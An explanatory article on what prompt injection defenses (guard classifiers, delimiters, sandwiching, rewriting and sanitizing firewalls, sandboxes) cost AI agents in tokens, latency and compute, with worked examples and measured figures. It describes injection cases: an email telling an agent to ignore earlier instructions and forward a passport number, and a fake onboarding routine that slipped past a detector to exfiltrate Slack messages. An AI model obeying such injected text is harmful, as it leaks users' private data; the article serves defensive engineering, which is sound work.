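# What prompt injection defenses cost AI agents in latency, tokens and compute

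## How an agent spends tokens and time

An AI agent is a program that gives a large language model tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, and runs the model repeatedly until it finishes a task. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers, which exposes it to prompt injection. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text, such as an email or web page, that are meant to make the agent act against its user's wishes. OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications three years in a row, according to *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

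Most defenses against prompt injection add work. Some run a small model over incoming text, some make extra model calls to check what the agent is about to do, and others rebuild the agent so that the part choosing the actions never sees untrusted text. This work uses hardware time, makes users wait longer, and consumes tokens, the units of text that a model reads (input tokens) and writes (output tokens) and that providers charge for. Researchers often report the overhead as a multiplier, which is the tokens, time or compute used with the defense divided by the amount used without it, so 1.0 means no overhead. The amount an agent uses without a defense depends on how it runs.

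### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the definitions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a tool call, such as a request to run a command that lists files, or a message with no tool call, which is the final answer and ends the loop. After a tool call, the program executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. Each model call in this loop is a step, and the text a tool returns is a tool result.

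*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes two optional stages, both of which add tokens. The agent may fetch documents from a database before the model responds, and the model may write out its reasoning before it produces a tool call.

He and colleagues write the context at step t as

H_t = (T, A_1 … A_{t−1}, O_1 … O_{t−1})

where T is the user's task, the A's are the past actions and the O's are the past tool results. The model keeps no memory between calls, so anything that should influence the next action has to be in the prompt again. Codex therefore sends the full history with every request. OpenAI's interface does offer a way to point to a stored earlier response instead, but Codex does not use it, partly to accommodate customers whose contracts bar OpenAI from retaining their data. The option would save network traffic.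 It would not spare the model from processing the history.

### How a tool result becomes an attack

In an example from He and colleagues, a user asks an email assistant to summarize the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. The agent calls its mail tool, which adds the text of every message to the context. One message, from an attacker, contains an order to ignore all earlier instructions and forward the user's passport number to an outside address. On the next step, the model reads the user's request and the attacker's order as parts of one sequence of tokens.

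Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness to this shared context. Developers mark off system instructions, user text and tool results with separators, but nothing in the model enforces a difference in authority between them. If the model follows the attacker's instruction, it produces a tool call in the same format as any other, and the program executes it.

Injected text doesn't have to look like an order. One example from He and colleagues got past PromptArmor, a defense that uses a language model to find injections in incoming text. The example described a supposed routine for new employees that required someone to collect the messages from every Slack channel and send them to an outside site for an audit. Such text is a reason to check the agent's actions as well as its inputs. Checking actions usually takes more compute, because a checker can rarely judge an action without knowing the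 user's task and some of the history.

### Counting the tokens

Let P be the number of tokens in the starting prompt, o the output of each step and r the length of each tool result. At step k the prompt holds the starting prompt plus k − 1 earlier outputs and k − 1 tool results, which makes P + (k − 1)(o + r) tokens. Summing over n steps gives

input tokens = nP + (o + r) · n(n − 1)/2

and the output comes to n · o tokens.

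In an example task with P = 2,000, o = 100 and r = 800, the agent makes five model calls and receives four tool results.

| Step | Input tokens | Output tokens | Ends in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 100 | tool call |
| 2 | 2,900 | 100 | tool call |
| 3 | 3,800 | 100 | tool call |
| 4 | 4,700 | 100 | tool call |
| 5 | 5,600 | 100 | final answer |
| Total | 19,000 | 500 | |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*). Anthropic's *Pricing* still listed both rates in November. At those prices, the task costs about $0.086, with $0.076 for input and $0.010 for output. Output is under 3% of the tokens but about 12% of the cost.

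The four tool results contain 3,200 tokens but account for 8,000 of the input tokens, because the model processes the first result four times, the second three times, and so on. A defense that reads each tool result once therefore processes much less text than the agent, while one that rereads the whole context at every step processes about as much.

The second term of the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. With the same P, o and r, a ten-step run uses 60,500 input tokens, more than three times the five-step total, and a hundred-step run uses about 4.66 million.

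The example task is illustrative, not measured, and its numbers are small for many real agents. According to Anthropic, its ready-made set of browser tools adds about 6,600 input tokens to a request, and an average web page comes to about 2,500. With both figures in the formula and everything else unchanged, the five steps take 69,000 input tokens and cost about $0.29. The 100 output tokens per step are also low for a model that reasons before it answers. Opus 5.5 always does, and developers can lower the effort but cannot switch the reasoning off, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). If each step added 500 reasoning tokens that stayed in the history, the original example would cost about $0.16.

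Dollar prices also go out of date quickly. According to the timeline in Woolf's *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (2026), OpenAI announced its small model GPT-5.6 Luna on 26 June at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. Ratios between prices are more stable, though they change too. At the prices listed in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens for the flagships that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in November 2026, and three times as much for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max.

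### Prompt caching

Prompt caching reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, which is billed at a reduced rate. It suits agent loops because each prompt is the previous prompt with new text added at the end. The beginning has to match exactly. Bolin recounts that an early version of Codex lost the cache because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order from one request to the next. When the working directory or permissions change mid-conversation, Codex now appends a message about the change instead of editing the earlier text. A defense that edits earlier text loses the discount from the edit onward.

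The $0.086 for the example task assumes no caching. On Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $5 per million tokens to write text to the cache for five minutes, 25% more than the normal input price, and $0.20 per million to read it back, 5% of the normal price. If the provider caches everything it can, the run writes 5,600 tokens to the cache, reads 13,400 from it, and costs about $0.041.

Bolin says that cache hits make the work of running the model grow linearly rather than quadratically with the length of the conversation. The bill still grows quadratically, because the provider charges for every cached token on every step, though at a much lower rate. In the five-step example, cache reads are about 7% of the total cost with caching. Over a hundred steps of the same size, they are 58% of a total of roughly $1.57, compared with $18.82 without caching. This is consistent with the statement in Digital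 Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance* that cache reads make up most of the cost of agentic and coding work.

Very long runs also depart from the formula, because every model limits how many tokens one call can hold. Once the history passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The next prompt is then smaller, but most of it no longer matches the cache.

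### What sets latency

End-to-end latency is the time from the user's request to the agent's final answer, including any defense calls. Each step adds the time it takes to send the request over the network, read the prompt, write the output and run the tool. Bolin reports that running the model generally takes longer than the network traffic.

A model can process many prompt tokens at once, and caching lets it avoid reprocessing most of them. It writes output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A check that reads 3,000 tokens and answers with one word can therefore finish sooner than one that reads 300 and writes a paragraph. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the example task's 500 output tokens take 10 seconds to write, and 500 tokens of reasoning on each step would add another 50 seconds.

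An operator can pay for faster output to offset some of the time that a defense adds. For example, Anthropic's fast mode for Opus 5.5 generates up to 2.5 times as many tokens per second at double the price.

The delay a defense adds depends on the order of its calls as well as their length. An agent's own steps run in sequence because each needs the previous tool result. A defense call that must finish before the agent can continue adds its full duration to the wait. Calls that don't depend on each other can run in parallel, and then the user waits only for the slowest. Three independent two-second checks add six seconds in sequence and two in parallel, but use the same number of tokens either way. AttriGuard, a defense by He and colleagues, runs its checks in parallel, which shortens the wait, but it still brings token use to about twice the undefended level.

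A defense can also use compute that doesn't appear on the token bill. An operator that runs a small scanning model on its own servers pays for processors and memory whether or not they are in use, so the cost per call depends on how much traffic the servers handle.

### Where a defense can add work

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 papers on defenses and sorted them by where the defenses intervene: 18 work on the text going into or out of the model, 7 on the model itself, and 16 on the agent's actions and their effects. To measure overhead, it helps to group defenses instead by where they add work to the agent's loop.

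A defense can add work by scanning each tool result for injections, or rewriting it, before the agent's next step. This work grows with the amount of untrusted text, and if the agent has to wait for it, every tool result adds a delay.

A defense can also check a tool call after the model proposes it and before the program executes it. Another model may judge whether the call serves the user's request, or the agent's own model may rerun the step with the untrusted text masked or weakened to see whether it still produces the call. Either check may need much of the context, so it can use about as many tokens and as much time as the step it guards.

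A developer can defend an agent by splitting it so that one model plans from trusted text only, while another reads the untrusted text and cannot call tools. The split agent can use more or fewer tokens, and more or less time, than the simple loop, depending on how many model calls it makes and how long its plans are.

Defenses can also enforce rules outside any model. Ordinary code can compare a tool call with a list of permitted actions, or an operating-system sandbox (a confined environment with limited file and network access) can block what the rules forbid. These checks use no tokens and very little time once the rules exist. Some systems have a language model write the rules from the user's request, which adds a model call, and some stop to ask the user, which can take longer than any model call. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox confines the agent's built-in shell tool but not tools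 from outside suppliers, which have to enforce their own restrictions.

Training the model to resist injections adds no call to the run, so it falls outside all four places. Anthropic says in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) that Opus 5.5 is more resistant to prompt injection than its predecessor, Opus 5. The developer pays for that training in advance, and the operator pays for it, if at all, through the price per token.

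Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low latency, which is one reason operators use more than one. A layered defense applies several defenses to the same run, usually at different places in the loop, so that an injection that gets past one still has to get past the next. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic combined defenses in this way around Opus 5.5, adding a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before execution and releasing an open-source sandbox. The tokens used by each layer add up, but the delays add up only where one layer has to wait for another.

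## Scanning text with small guard models

A guard model is a small classifier that labels text as an injection or benign. When a tool returns an email or a web page, the program running the agent passes the text to the guard model and adds it to the agent's history only if the label is benign. A scan is easy to add to an existing agent because the agent's model, tools and instructions stay the same.

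### One scan, step by step

Most guard models accept only short texts. Meta's Prompt Guard 2, a pair of free models, has a limit of 512 tokens, according to the model card for the larger one, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*. A program has to split longer texts into windows, which Meta recommends scanning in parallel.

The guard model processes each window in one forward pass, a single run of the text through the network's layers. The last layer outputs a score that estimates how likely the window is to contain an injection. The program then combines the scores, commonly by keeping the highest, because one bad window is enough to hijack an agent and averaging would let a long harmless document lower the score of a short attack. If the combined score is over a set limit, the program withholds the text, stops the run or asks the user what to do. Otherwise the text enters the agent's history word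 for word.

The scan leaves the text unchanged, so the next prompt still begins exactly like the previous one and prompt caching keeps working. Each tool result also needs only one scan.

A cut between windows can split an injection so that neither half looks suspicious. To avoid this, the program can let neighboring windows overlap, at the price of more windows. For a text of n tokens, a window of w tokens and an overlap of v tokens, the number of windows is

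(n − v) / (w − v), rounded up.

An 800-token tool result needs two 512-token windows, even with an overlap of 200 tokens. A web page of 2,500 tokens, the average Anthropic gives, needs five windows without overlap, seven with an overlap of 128 tokens and nine with an overlap of 256. These counts are approximate because a guard model may split the same text into more or fewer tokens than the agent's model does.

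### Why a scan takes so little time

A guard model is a classifier, so it writes no output tokens and needs one forward pass per window of text. An agent's model needs a forward pass for each token it writes, so a 100-token tool call takes 100 passes.

Each pass also takes little compute because the network is small. The two Prompt Guard 2 models have 22 million and 86 million parameters, the learned numbers in a network. By comparison, DeepSeek-V3, which *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) tests as a detector, has 671 billion.

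Scanning time still grows with the amount of text. The network compares every token in a window with every other, so this part of the work grows with the square of the window's length. Fixed windows limit that growth because each extra window adds the same amount of work. A single pass over 2,048 tokens would involve about 4.2 million pairs of tokens, while four windows of 512 involve about 1 million.

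A graphics processor (GPU) can run several windows as one batch. Until the processor is fully occupied, a batch takes only a little longer than a single window. After that, doubling the number of windows about doubles the time. Operators with many users can also batch windows from different agents, which lets each processor complete more scans but can delay individual ones.

### Measured latencies

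On an Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU, Meta measured 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token window for the 86-million-parameter model and 19.3 ms for the 22-million one. The main benefit of the slower model is its coverage of other languages. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which presents the guardrail system Meta built around these models, says the smaller one is weaker on multilingual text because its base network has no multilingual version.

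ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard are standalone text classifiers built on DeBERTa, a family of Microsoft language models that many other detectors also use. ProtectAI's detector has 184 million parameters, and *Bypassing Prompt Guards* describes it as widely adopted by enterprises. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) reports that it takes 18.4 ms per prompt on a V100, an older GPU, and uses 0.74 GB of memory. PIGuard's developers trained it to raise fewer false alarms on harmless text that contains typical attack words. This training doesn't make scans faster, so any savings come from blocking less harmless text.

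In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) timed ten detectors, including one of their own, on conversations. The table includes some of their results. The last three rows are for large language models trained as safety classifiers.

| Detector | Hardware | Text scanned | Latency | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | A100 | 512 tokens | 19.3 ms | Meta |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | A100 | 512 tokens | 92.4 ms | Meta |
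| Prompt Guard 2 86M | A100 | one conversation turn | 4 ms | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| ProtectAI v2 | V100 | one test prompt | 18.4 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | A100 | one conversation turn | 43 ms | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | A100 | one conversation turn | 125 ms | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 2 | V100 | one test prompt | 141 ms | *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* |

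The rows are comparable only within a source. Across sources, a model with 12 billion parameters appears to be twice as fast as one with 86 million, and the same Prompt Guard model takes 92.4 ms in one test and 4 ms in another on the same type of GPU. Albrethsen and colleagues tested conversation turns, which are often much shorter than 512 tokens, and ran models in reduced precision where they could, which is faster. Those two differences may not explain a 23-fold gap. Meta's figure of 92.4 ms is safer for planning because it is for a full window.

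### AdvGuard

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent timings for a guard. The guard, AdvGuard, was built to stop users from extracting an application's hidden instructions through a series of questions. It reads the user's messages, and its design explicitly leaves out attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools, so as it stands it would not protect an agent from an injected web page. Its timings still show how much latency a guard adds when it keeps track of a whole session.

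AdvGuard first scores each message by itself with a DeBERTa classifier, then links it to the most similar earlier message in the session. If a cluster of linked messages grows unusually large, a second classifier examines the cluster's shape. Over 1,000 consecutive queries at a sequence length of 512, AdvGuard averaged 32.96 ms per query. It finished 95% of queries within 54.7 ms and 99% within 98.9 ms. The evaluation used Nvidia H100s, which are newer GPUs than the A100.

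Session tracking takes most of that time. The DeBERTa classifier takes about 8 ms at the median, while updating the links between messages takes about 27 ms. Nayan and colleagues measured the parts separately, and some overlap, so the times don't add up exactly. Linking each message to its three nearest neighbors instead of one roughly tripled the latency, to between 86 and 105 ms depending on the dataset.

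AdvGuard handled 21.9 queries per second. Two detectors that look at each message in isolation, one of them Prompt Guard 2, handled 35 to 39 per second, or 26 to 29 ms per query. That latency falls between the table's two figures for Prompt Guard 2 86M.

### Scanning on a CPU or through a hosted service

An operator without a GPU can run a small guard model on a CPU, but it will be slower because a CPU does far fewer calculations at once. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* reports that a detector from the LangKit toolkit took 11.7 ms on a V100 GPU and 110 ms on ten CPU cores. Throughput changed by a larger factor, falling from 170 prompts per second to 12. The detector that Albrethsen and colleagues built took 19 ms on a GPU and 474 ms on a free cloud machine with only a CPU.

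Some simpler detectors can run without a GPU. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) describes a chain of detectors that begins with fixed text patterns and a classifier based on word frequencies, which needs about 80 MB of ordinary memory. A 2-billion-parameter guard model in the same comparison needs about 4.2 GB of GPU memory. The models in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) run in milliseconds on a CPU, except for a small generative model, which takes about 128 ms on a desktop and 179 ms on two virtual cores.

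A hosted service adds a fixed delay to each request for the network round trip. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 77 ms per turn for Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield, 81 ms for Google's Model Armor and 235 ms for the Amazon equivalent, all including some network time. A small classifier on their own GPU took 4 ms, so the round trip and the provider's handling can easily take longer than the scan. An agent that sends all the windows of a document at the same time waits for roughly one round trip, but it may still need many requests. The cloud provider Groq hosts the 22-million-parameter Prompt Guard with the same 512-token limit, so a long page takes one request per window. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* gives the price as $0.03 per million tokens.

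### The example task

The example task has four tool results of 800 tokens each, which makes eight windows. Scanning them one at a time at Meta's latencies adds 0.74 seconds to the run with the larger Prompt Guard model and 0.15 seconds with the smaller one. Scanning both windows of each result in one batch would halve these times if a batch takes no longer than a single window.

In the example, the model writes 100 tokens per step, which takes 2 seconds at the assumed 50 tokens per second. The larger guard scans one result in 0.18 seconds, or 9% of that time. Over the whole run, the larger guard adds about 7% to the 10 seconds of writing, and the smaller one adds 1.5%. The actual overhead would be lower, because the 10 seconds exclude the time to read prompts and run tools. If the model also writes 500 tokens of reasoning per step, the larger guard adds little more than 1%.

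On the ten CPU cores from the LangKit test, scanning eight windows at 110 ms each would take 0.88 seconds, still less than half the time of one model step.

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) measures the delay from a defense for chatbots that answer questions from retrieved documents. On an A100, the scanner for retrieved text took 9.7 ms at the median, and the full defense, which also checks the user's input and the chatbot's answer, took 61.2 ms. The chatbot's own model usually takes between 300 and 2,000 ms to respond, so the full defense adds between 3% and 20% to the response time, with the largest percentage on the shortest answers. For the same reason, a fixed delay slows an agent step that ends in a brief tool call proportionally more than a step that writes a long report.

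### Large language models as detectors

An operator can also ask a full language model whether a text contains an injection. *PromptShield* (2025) includes a prompt that defines prompt injection, presents the text and instructs the model to respond with 1 or 0. Such a detector reads the text once and writes a single token, so it spends nearly all of its time reading.

*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system of this type, built on a language model with a few billion active parameters. Each call begins with the same long instructions, so the server can reuse the work of processing them. The system rejects any prompt over 4,096 tokens before it reaches the GPU, but the example task's 800-token results would fit without being split into windows. Median latency is between 19 and 25 ms, excluding network time. A language model can therefore match a small classifier's latency when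 it is compact, writes one token and runs on its operator's own hardware.

Larger general-purpose models take longer, and most operators reach them over a network. Albrethsen and colleagues measured 317 ms per turn for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. Four such calls would add about 1.3 seconds to the example task. If the instructions take 150 tokens, the four calls would use 3,800 input tokens. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, those tokens would cost about $0.015, or 18% of the $0.086 that the task costs without defenses. With GPT-5.6 Luna at its reduced price, they would cost less than 1% of that amount.

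These estimates hold only if the detector answers immediately. *Bypassing Prompt Guards* tests YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model from Alibaba, in a mode that gives a one-token verdict and in one that writes out its reasoning first. If a detector writes 200 tokens of reasoning for each result in the example task at 50 tokens per second, it takes 4 seconds per result and 16 seconds in total, which is longer than the agent spends writing. Opus 5.5 always reasons, so developers can't get a one-token verdict from it.

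The amount of text scanned also matters. A detector that rereads the agent's whole context after each tool result would read 17,000 tokens in the example task, almost as many as the agent's 19,000, instead of the 3,200 in the tool results. Albrethsen and colleagues tested four language models on jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules, spread over several turns. All four did at least as well with only the last five turns as with the whole conversation. Rereading is probably even less likely to help with the best-known injections, which fit in a single document, though an attacker could split one across several.

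An injection can also hijack a language model that is used to scan untrusted text, and DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, makes use of this weakness. It prompts a fine-tuned language model to repeat a secret string, followed by the suspect text. If the model doesn't return the string, the text has probably overridden the instruction, and DataSentinel treats it as an injection. Generating a short string instead of one token adds only a fraction of a second. The main overhead is the compute needed to run a large model over every tool result, so some operators use a large detector only on text that a small one has flagged.

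### Tail latency

Typical scan times understate the delay on some requests. In the tests of *Persona Guardrail*, the slowest 1% of requests took at least four times as long as the median. As traffic grew from 5 to 50 requests per second, the median rose from 19 to 25 ms and the 99th percentile rose from 77 to 104 ms.

Agents run into these slow scans more often than chatbots do, because one task can involve dozens of scans. If one scan in a hundred is slow and the delays are independent, an agent that scans 40 tool results has a 33% chance of at least one slow scan, compared with 4% for the four results of the example task. When the scans run one after another, a slow one adds little to the total time. At AdvGuard's average of 33 ms, 40 scans take 1.3 seconds, and a scan at the 99th percentile adds less than a tenth of a second to that.

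Slow requests matter more when windows are scanned in parallel, because the agent waits for the slowest one. If the program sends the ten windows of a long document as separate requests, then half the time the slowest takes longer than a single window's 93rd percentile latency. With the latencies in *Persona Guardrail*, the typical wait would be about 60 ms or more, not 19 to 25 ms. With fifty windows, the typical wait is close to the 99th percentile. Running the windows as one batch on one GPU avoids this, since they all finish together.

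Hosted services can take much longer when a connection fails or a server is overloaded. Operators therefore set a time limit and must decide whether the agent stops or continues with unscanned text when a scan exceeds it.

### What a wrong block costs

When a guard flags a harmless text, the agent loses information it needed. Suppose the guard wrongly blocks the third tool result in the example task, the program puts a 50-token notice in its place, and the agent finds the same information elsewhere with one more call. The run then takes six steps and uses 23,250 input tokens instead of 19,000. It costs 22% more and takes at least 2 seconds longer, a delay several times the total scanning time. Calling the same tool again would not help, because the classifier gives the same text the same score. If the program ends the run instead and the user starts over, the first three steps, about 47%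 of the task's normal cost, are wasted.

The chance of a wrong block grows with the number of windows. Meta compares its models at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that they flag one harmless text in a hundred. At that rate, if errors are independent, 7.7% of runs with eight windows and 55% of runs with 80 windows would have at least one wrong block. With a 7.7% chance of a 2-second repeat, wrong blocks add an average of 0.15 seconds to the example task, as long as the smaller Prompt Guard model takes to scan. If the agent also writes 500 tokens of reasoning at each step, the average rises to 0.9 seconds, longer than the larger model takes to scan, so a guard with fewer false alarms can save more time than a faster one.

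Wrong blocks may be rarer in practice. *LlamaFirewall* reports a test that used recorded runs of ten language models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks. In runs without an attack, a completed task counted as failed if the guard flagged anything. With the larger Prompt Guard model, the share of completed tasks fell from 47.7% to 47.0%, a loss of about one completed task in 66. The smaller model lost none. Because the runs were recordings, no agent could recover from a block, so the test measured lost tasks but not the overhead of repeated steps.

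Length limits can also block legitimate prompts. *Persona Guardrail* reports that 2.1% of production traffic exceeds its 4,096-token cap. Rejecting those prompts keeps latency low for other traffic, but an agent that reads long contracts or web pages would lose legitimate documents and have to fetch them again in smaller pieces.

When a detector ends a run by blocking an attack, the agent uses no more time, tokens or compute on that run, so in tests with many attacks an agent with a detector can appear faster than one with no defense.

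## Rewriting untrusted text before the agent reads it

When a guard model finds an injection in a long email, the agent usually loses the whole email. Other defenses alter the text and let the agent read the result. Some only add markers or reminders around the text. Others have a model write a cleaned copy, or drop the parts that have little to do with the user's request.

### Markers and reminders

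Delimiters are unusual characters, such as « », that the program puts around each tool result, usually with a sentence in the system prompt telling the model to treat the enclosed text as data. Many papers call this spotlighting. The sandwich defense repeats the user's request after each tool result, so the model reads it last. Neither defense needs an extra model call. Both only append text to the history, so prompt caching still works.

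If the delimiters take 10 tokens per result and their explanation takes 50 tokens in the starting prompt, the example task's input grows from 19,000 to 19,350 tokens, which raises its price by less than 2%. Repeating a 50-token request after each of the four results adds 500 input tokens and raises the price by a little over 2%.

Wang and colleagues measured both defenses with GPT-4o-mini on AgentPI, their benchmark of tasks in which the agent's next action depends on what it has just read. The sandwich defense used 7% more input tokens and 5% more time than the undefended agent. Delimiters used 3% fewer input tokens and 6% less time. Delimiters can't make a prompt shorter, so the reduction must come from differences between runs, such as the agent finishing in fewer steps. Differences of about 5% in either direction are probably noise.

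Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found a much larger increase in tokens from repeating the request. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, delimiters raised the mean input per task by 4%, from 3,764 tokens to 3,914, while repeating the request raised it by 56%, to 5,854. The median rose by only 24%, so a few long runs account for much of the increase. Output also rose by 28%, although the repeated request is itself input. The agent must have taken more steps or written more at each one, perhaps because it redid parts of the task after reading the request again.

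These defenses add little overhead, but they leave many attacks working. In the same tests, attacks succeeded in 58% of undefended runs, 42% of runs with delimiters and 28% of runs with a repeated request. Stronger protection usually requires another model call.

### What a rewriting pass costs

In a rewriting pass, a model reads a tool result and writes it out again without any injections. The agent then reads only the copy. If the result has r tokens and the instructions have i tokens, the model reads r + i tokens and writes about r. With an input price of p_in and an output price of p_out,

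cost per result = p_in · (r + i) + p_out · r

When output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, writing the copy costs five times as much as reading the original, and it also takes longer.

If each of the four rewriting calls in the example task includes 300 tokens of instructions, counting the user's request, the calls read 4,400 tokens and write 3,200 in total. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices they cost about $0.082, of which $0.064 is for output, and raise the task's price from about $0.086 to $0.168.

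Rewriting increases the delay by a larger factor than the price. At 50 tokens per second, each copy takes 16 seconds to write and the four take 64 seconds in total, compared with 10 seconds for everything the agent writes itself. The copies can't be written in parallel because the agent needs each one before it can choose its next action.

A developer can reduce the output by asking the model for only the injected passage or for a summary of the tool result. PromptArmor takes the first approach, then uses ordinary code to find the passage in the tool result by approximate matching and delete it. The table estimates the cost of both approaches for the example task, assuming that PromptArmor's answers average 20 tokens and the summaries 200.

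| Treatment of the tool results | Input tokens | Output tokens | Price | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19,000 | 500 | $0.086 | 10 s |
| Full rewriting | 23,400 | 3,700 | $0.168 | 74 s |
| Summary of 200 tokens | 17,400 | 1,300 | $0.096 | 26 s |
| Suspect passage only | 23,400 | 580 | $0.105 | 12 s |

The summaries cost less than PromptArmor's short answers, even though the model writes ten times as much, because the agent rereads each result at every later step and a summary gives it less to reread. Summaries also lose detail that the agent may need later.

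If PromptArmor's model first wrote 500 tokens of reasoning for each result, the price would rise to about $0.145 and the wait would increase by 40 seconds.

Caching raises the relative cost of full rewriting. It cuts the agent's own bill from $0.086 to about $0.041 but hardly affects the rewriting calls, because they are mostly output. The run then costs $0.122, or 3.0 times the undefended price, compared with 1.95 times without caching.

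The overhead also depends on the length of the run, because the defense rewrites each result once, while the agent processes its whole history at every step. Without caching, the overhead multiplier falls from 1.95 for five steps to 1.7 for ten and 1.1 for a hundred. With caching, a hundred-step run still costs 2.3 times as much as it would without the defense.

Rewriting an average web page of 2,500 tokens takes 50 seconds and adds about $0.061, or 70% of what the whole example task costs without a defense. A program could cut the page into five pieces and rewrite them in parallel, which would reduce the wait to about 10 seconds. Sending the instructions five times instead of once would add only half a cent. The larger problem, as with guard models, is that a cut can hide an injection by splitting it between two pieces.

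Using a cheaper model reduces the cost of rewriting more than the delay. At GPT-5.6 Luna's reduced price, the four full rewrites in the example task would cost less than half a cent, but they would still take about a minute unless the smaller model also generated text faster.

### The tool firewall study

Bhagwatkar and colleagues built and timed two defenses that sit between the agent and its tools, which they call firewalls. Neither needs any training.

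The Sanitizer gives a model the user's request and the tool result. The model returns a short explanation, a true-or-false verdict on whether the text was safe, and a sanitized version in the original format. It writes out the whole tool result even when it finds nothing wrong.

Before a tool call runs, the Minimizer uses a model to read the user's request, the tool's description and the agent's proposed arguments. The model then writes an explanation and a reduced set of arguments, so that an agent under an attacker's influence gives away less private data.

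The researchers ran AgentDojo with GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and recorded the total time for each configuration. The multipliers in the table are relative to the same model without a defense.

| Model | Defense | Benign runs | Multiplier | Attacked runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 511 s | 1.0 | 5,918 s | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Minimizer | 1,257 s | 2.5 | 13,278 s | 2.2 |
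| GPT-4o | Sanitizer | 1,697 s | 3.3 | 20,811 s | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1,280 s | 1.0 | 11,330 s | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Minimizer | 1,421 s | 1.1 | 11,502 s | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Sanitizer | 2,195 s | 1.7 | 46,782 s | 4.1 |

The attacked totals are larger mainly because AgentDojo has 949 attacked tasks and 97 benign ones. If the runs went one after another, GPT-4o took about 5 seconds per benign task without a defense, 13 seconds with the Minimizer and 17 seconds with the Sanitizer. Using both defenses took longer than using either one alone.

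The Minimizer is slow for a defense that handles such short text. A step that ends in a tool call may write only a few dozen tokens, so a second model call that writes an explanation and then the arguments can easily take as long as the step itself. Bad edits can add more steps. In one task, the agent wanted the prices of four hotels from a list it had found, but the Minimizer replaced them with the Ritz Paris, the Savoy and two other famous hotels, so the tool would have looked up the wrong names.

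The Sanitizer added similar amounts of time to benign runs with Qwen3-32B (915 seconds) and GPT-4o (1,186 seconds), but its multiplier was much lower with Qwen3-32B. Most of the difference between the multipliers arises because, without the defense, Qwen3-32B took two and a half times as long as GPT-4o to finish the same tasks.

With Qwen3-32B, the Sanitizer added about 9 seconds to each benign run and 37 seconds to each attacked one. With GPT-4o, it added about 12 and 16 seconds. Qwen3-32B may write longer explanations when it finds an injection, but that can't be confirmed from the totals alone.

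Failed runs also take time. In the study's main comparison, GPT-4o completed 83% of benign tasks without a defense and 74% with the Sanitizer, or 68% with the Sanitizer in the detailed results. The time per completed task was therefore 3.7 to 4.1 times the undefended figure, higher than the 3.3 in the table. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer. They attributed seven of the failures to mistakes by the agent and two to the Sanitizer removing something the agent needed.

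### The Sanitizer's token count

The Sanitizer appears to reduce input tokens. For the median task, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 0.51 times the undefended agent's input tokens and 2.67 times its output tokens. The means are 2,036 input and 1,675 output tokens per task with the Sanitizer, compared with 3,764 and 303 for the agent alone.

The Sanitizer row almost certainly covers only the Sanitizer's own calls. A defense that adds a call after every tool result is unlikely to halve the input, because the agent still has to read its own prompt and history, and the sanitized results are about as long as the originals. The row also has only 1.2 input tokens per output token, as expected from a model that mostly copies text, while the undefended agent has about 12.

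If so, the agent's tokens have to be added back. The mean task then takes about 5,800 input tokens and 1,980 output tokens, or 1.5 and 6.5 times the undefended amounts. At Opus 5.5's prices, the undefended task would cost about $0.021 and the defended one $0.063, or 3.0 times as much. If the row is instead a total, the defended task would cost 2.0 times as much. The output multiplier of 6.5 is close to the 7.4 for full rewriting in the example task.

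Neither multiplier is exact, because the researchers left out the tokens that describe the tools. OpenAI's interface doesn't show how it counts them. The agent reads these descriptions at every step and the Sanitizer doesn't need them, so including them would raise the undefended agent's token count and lower both multipliers.

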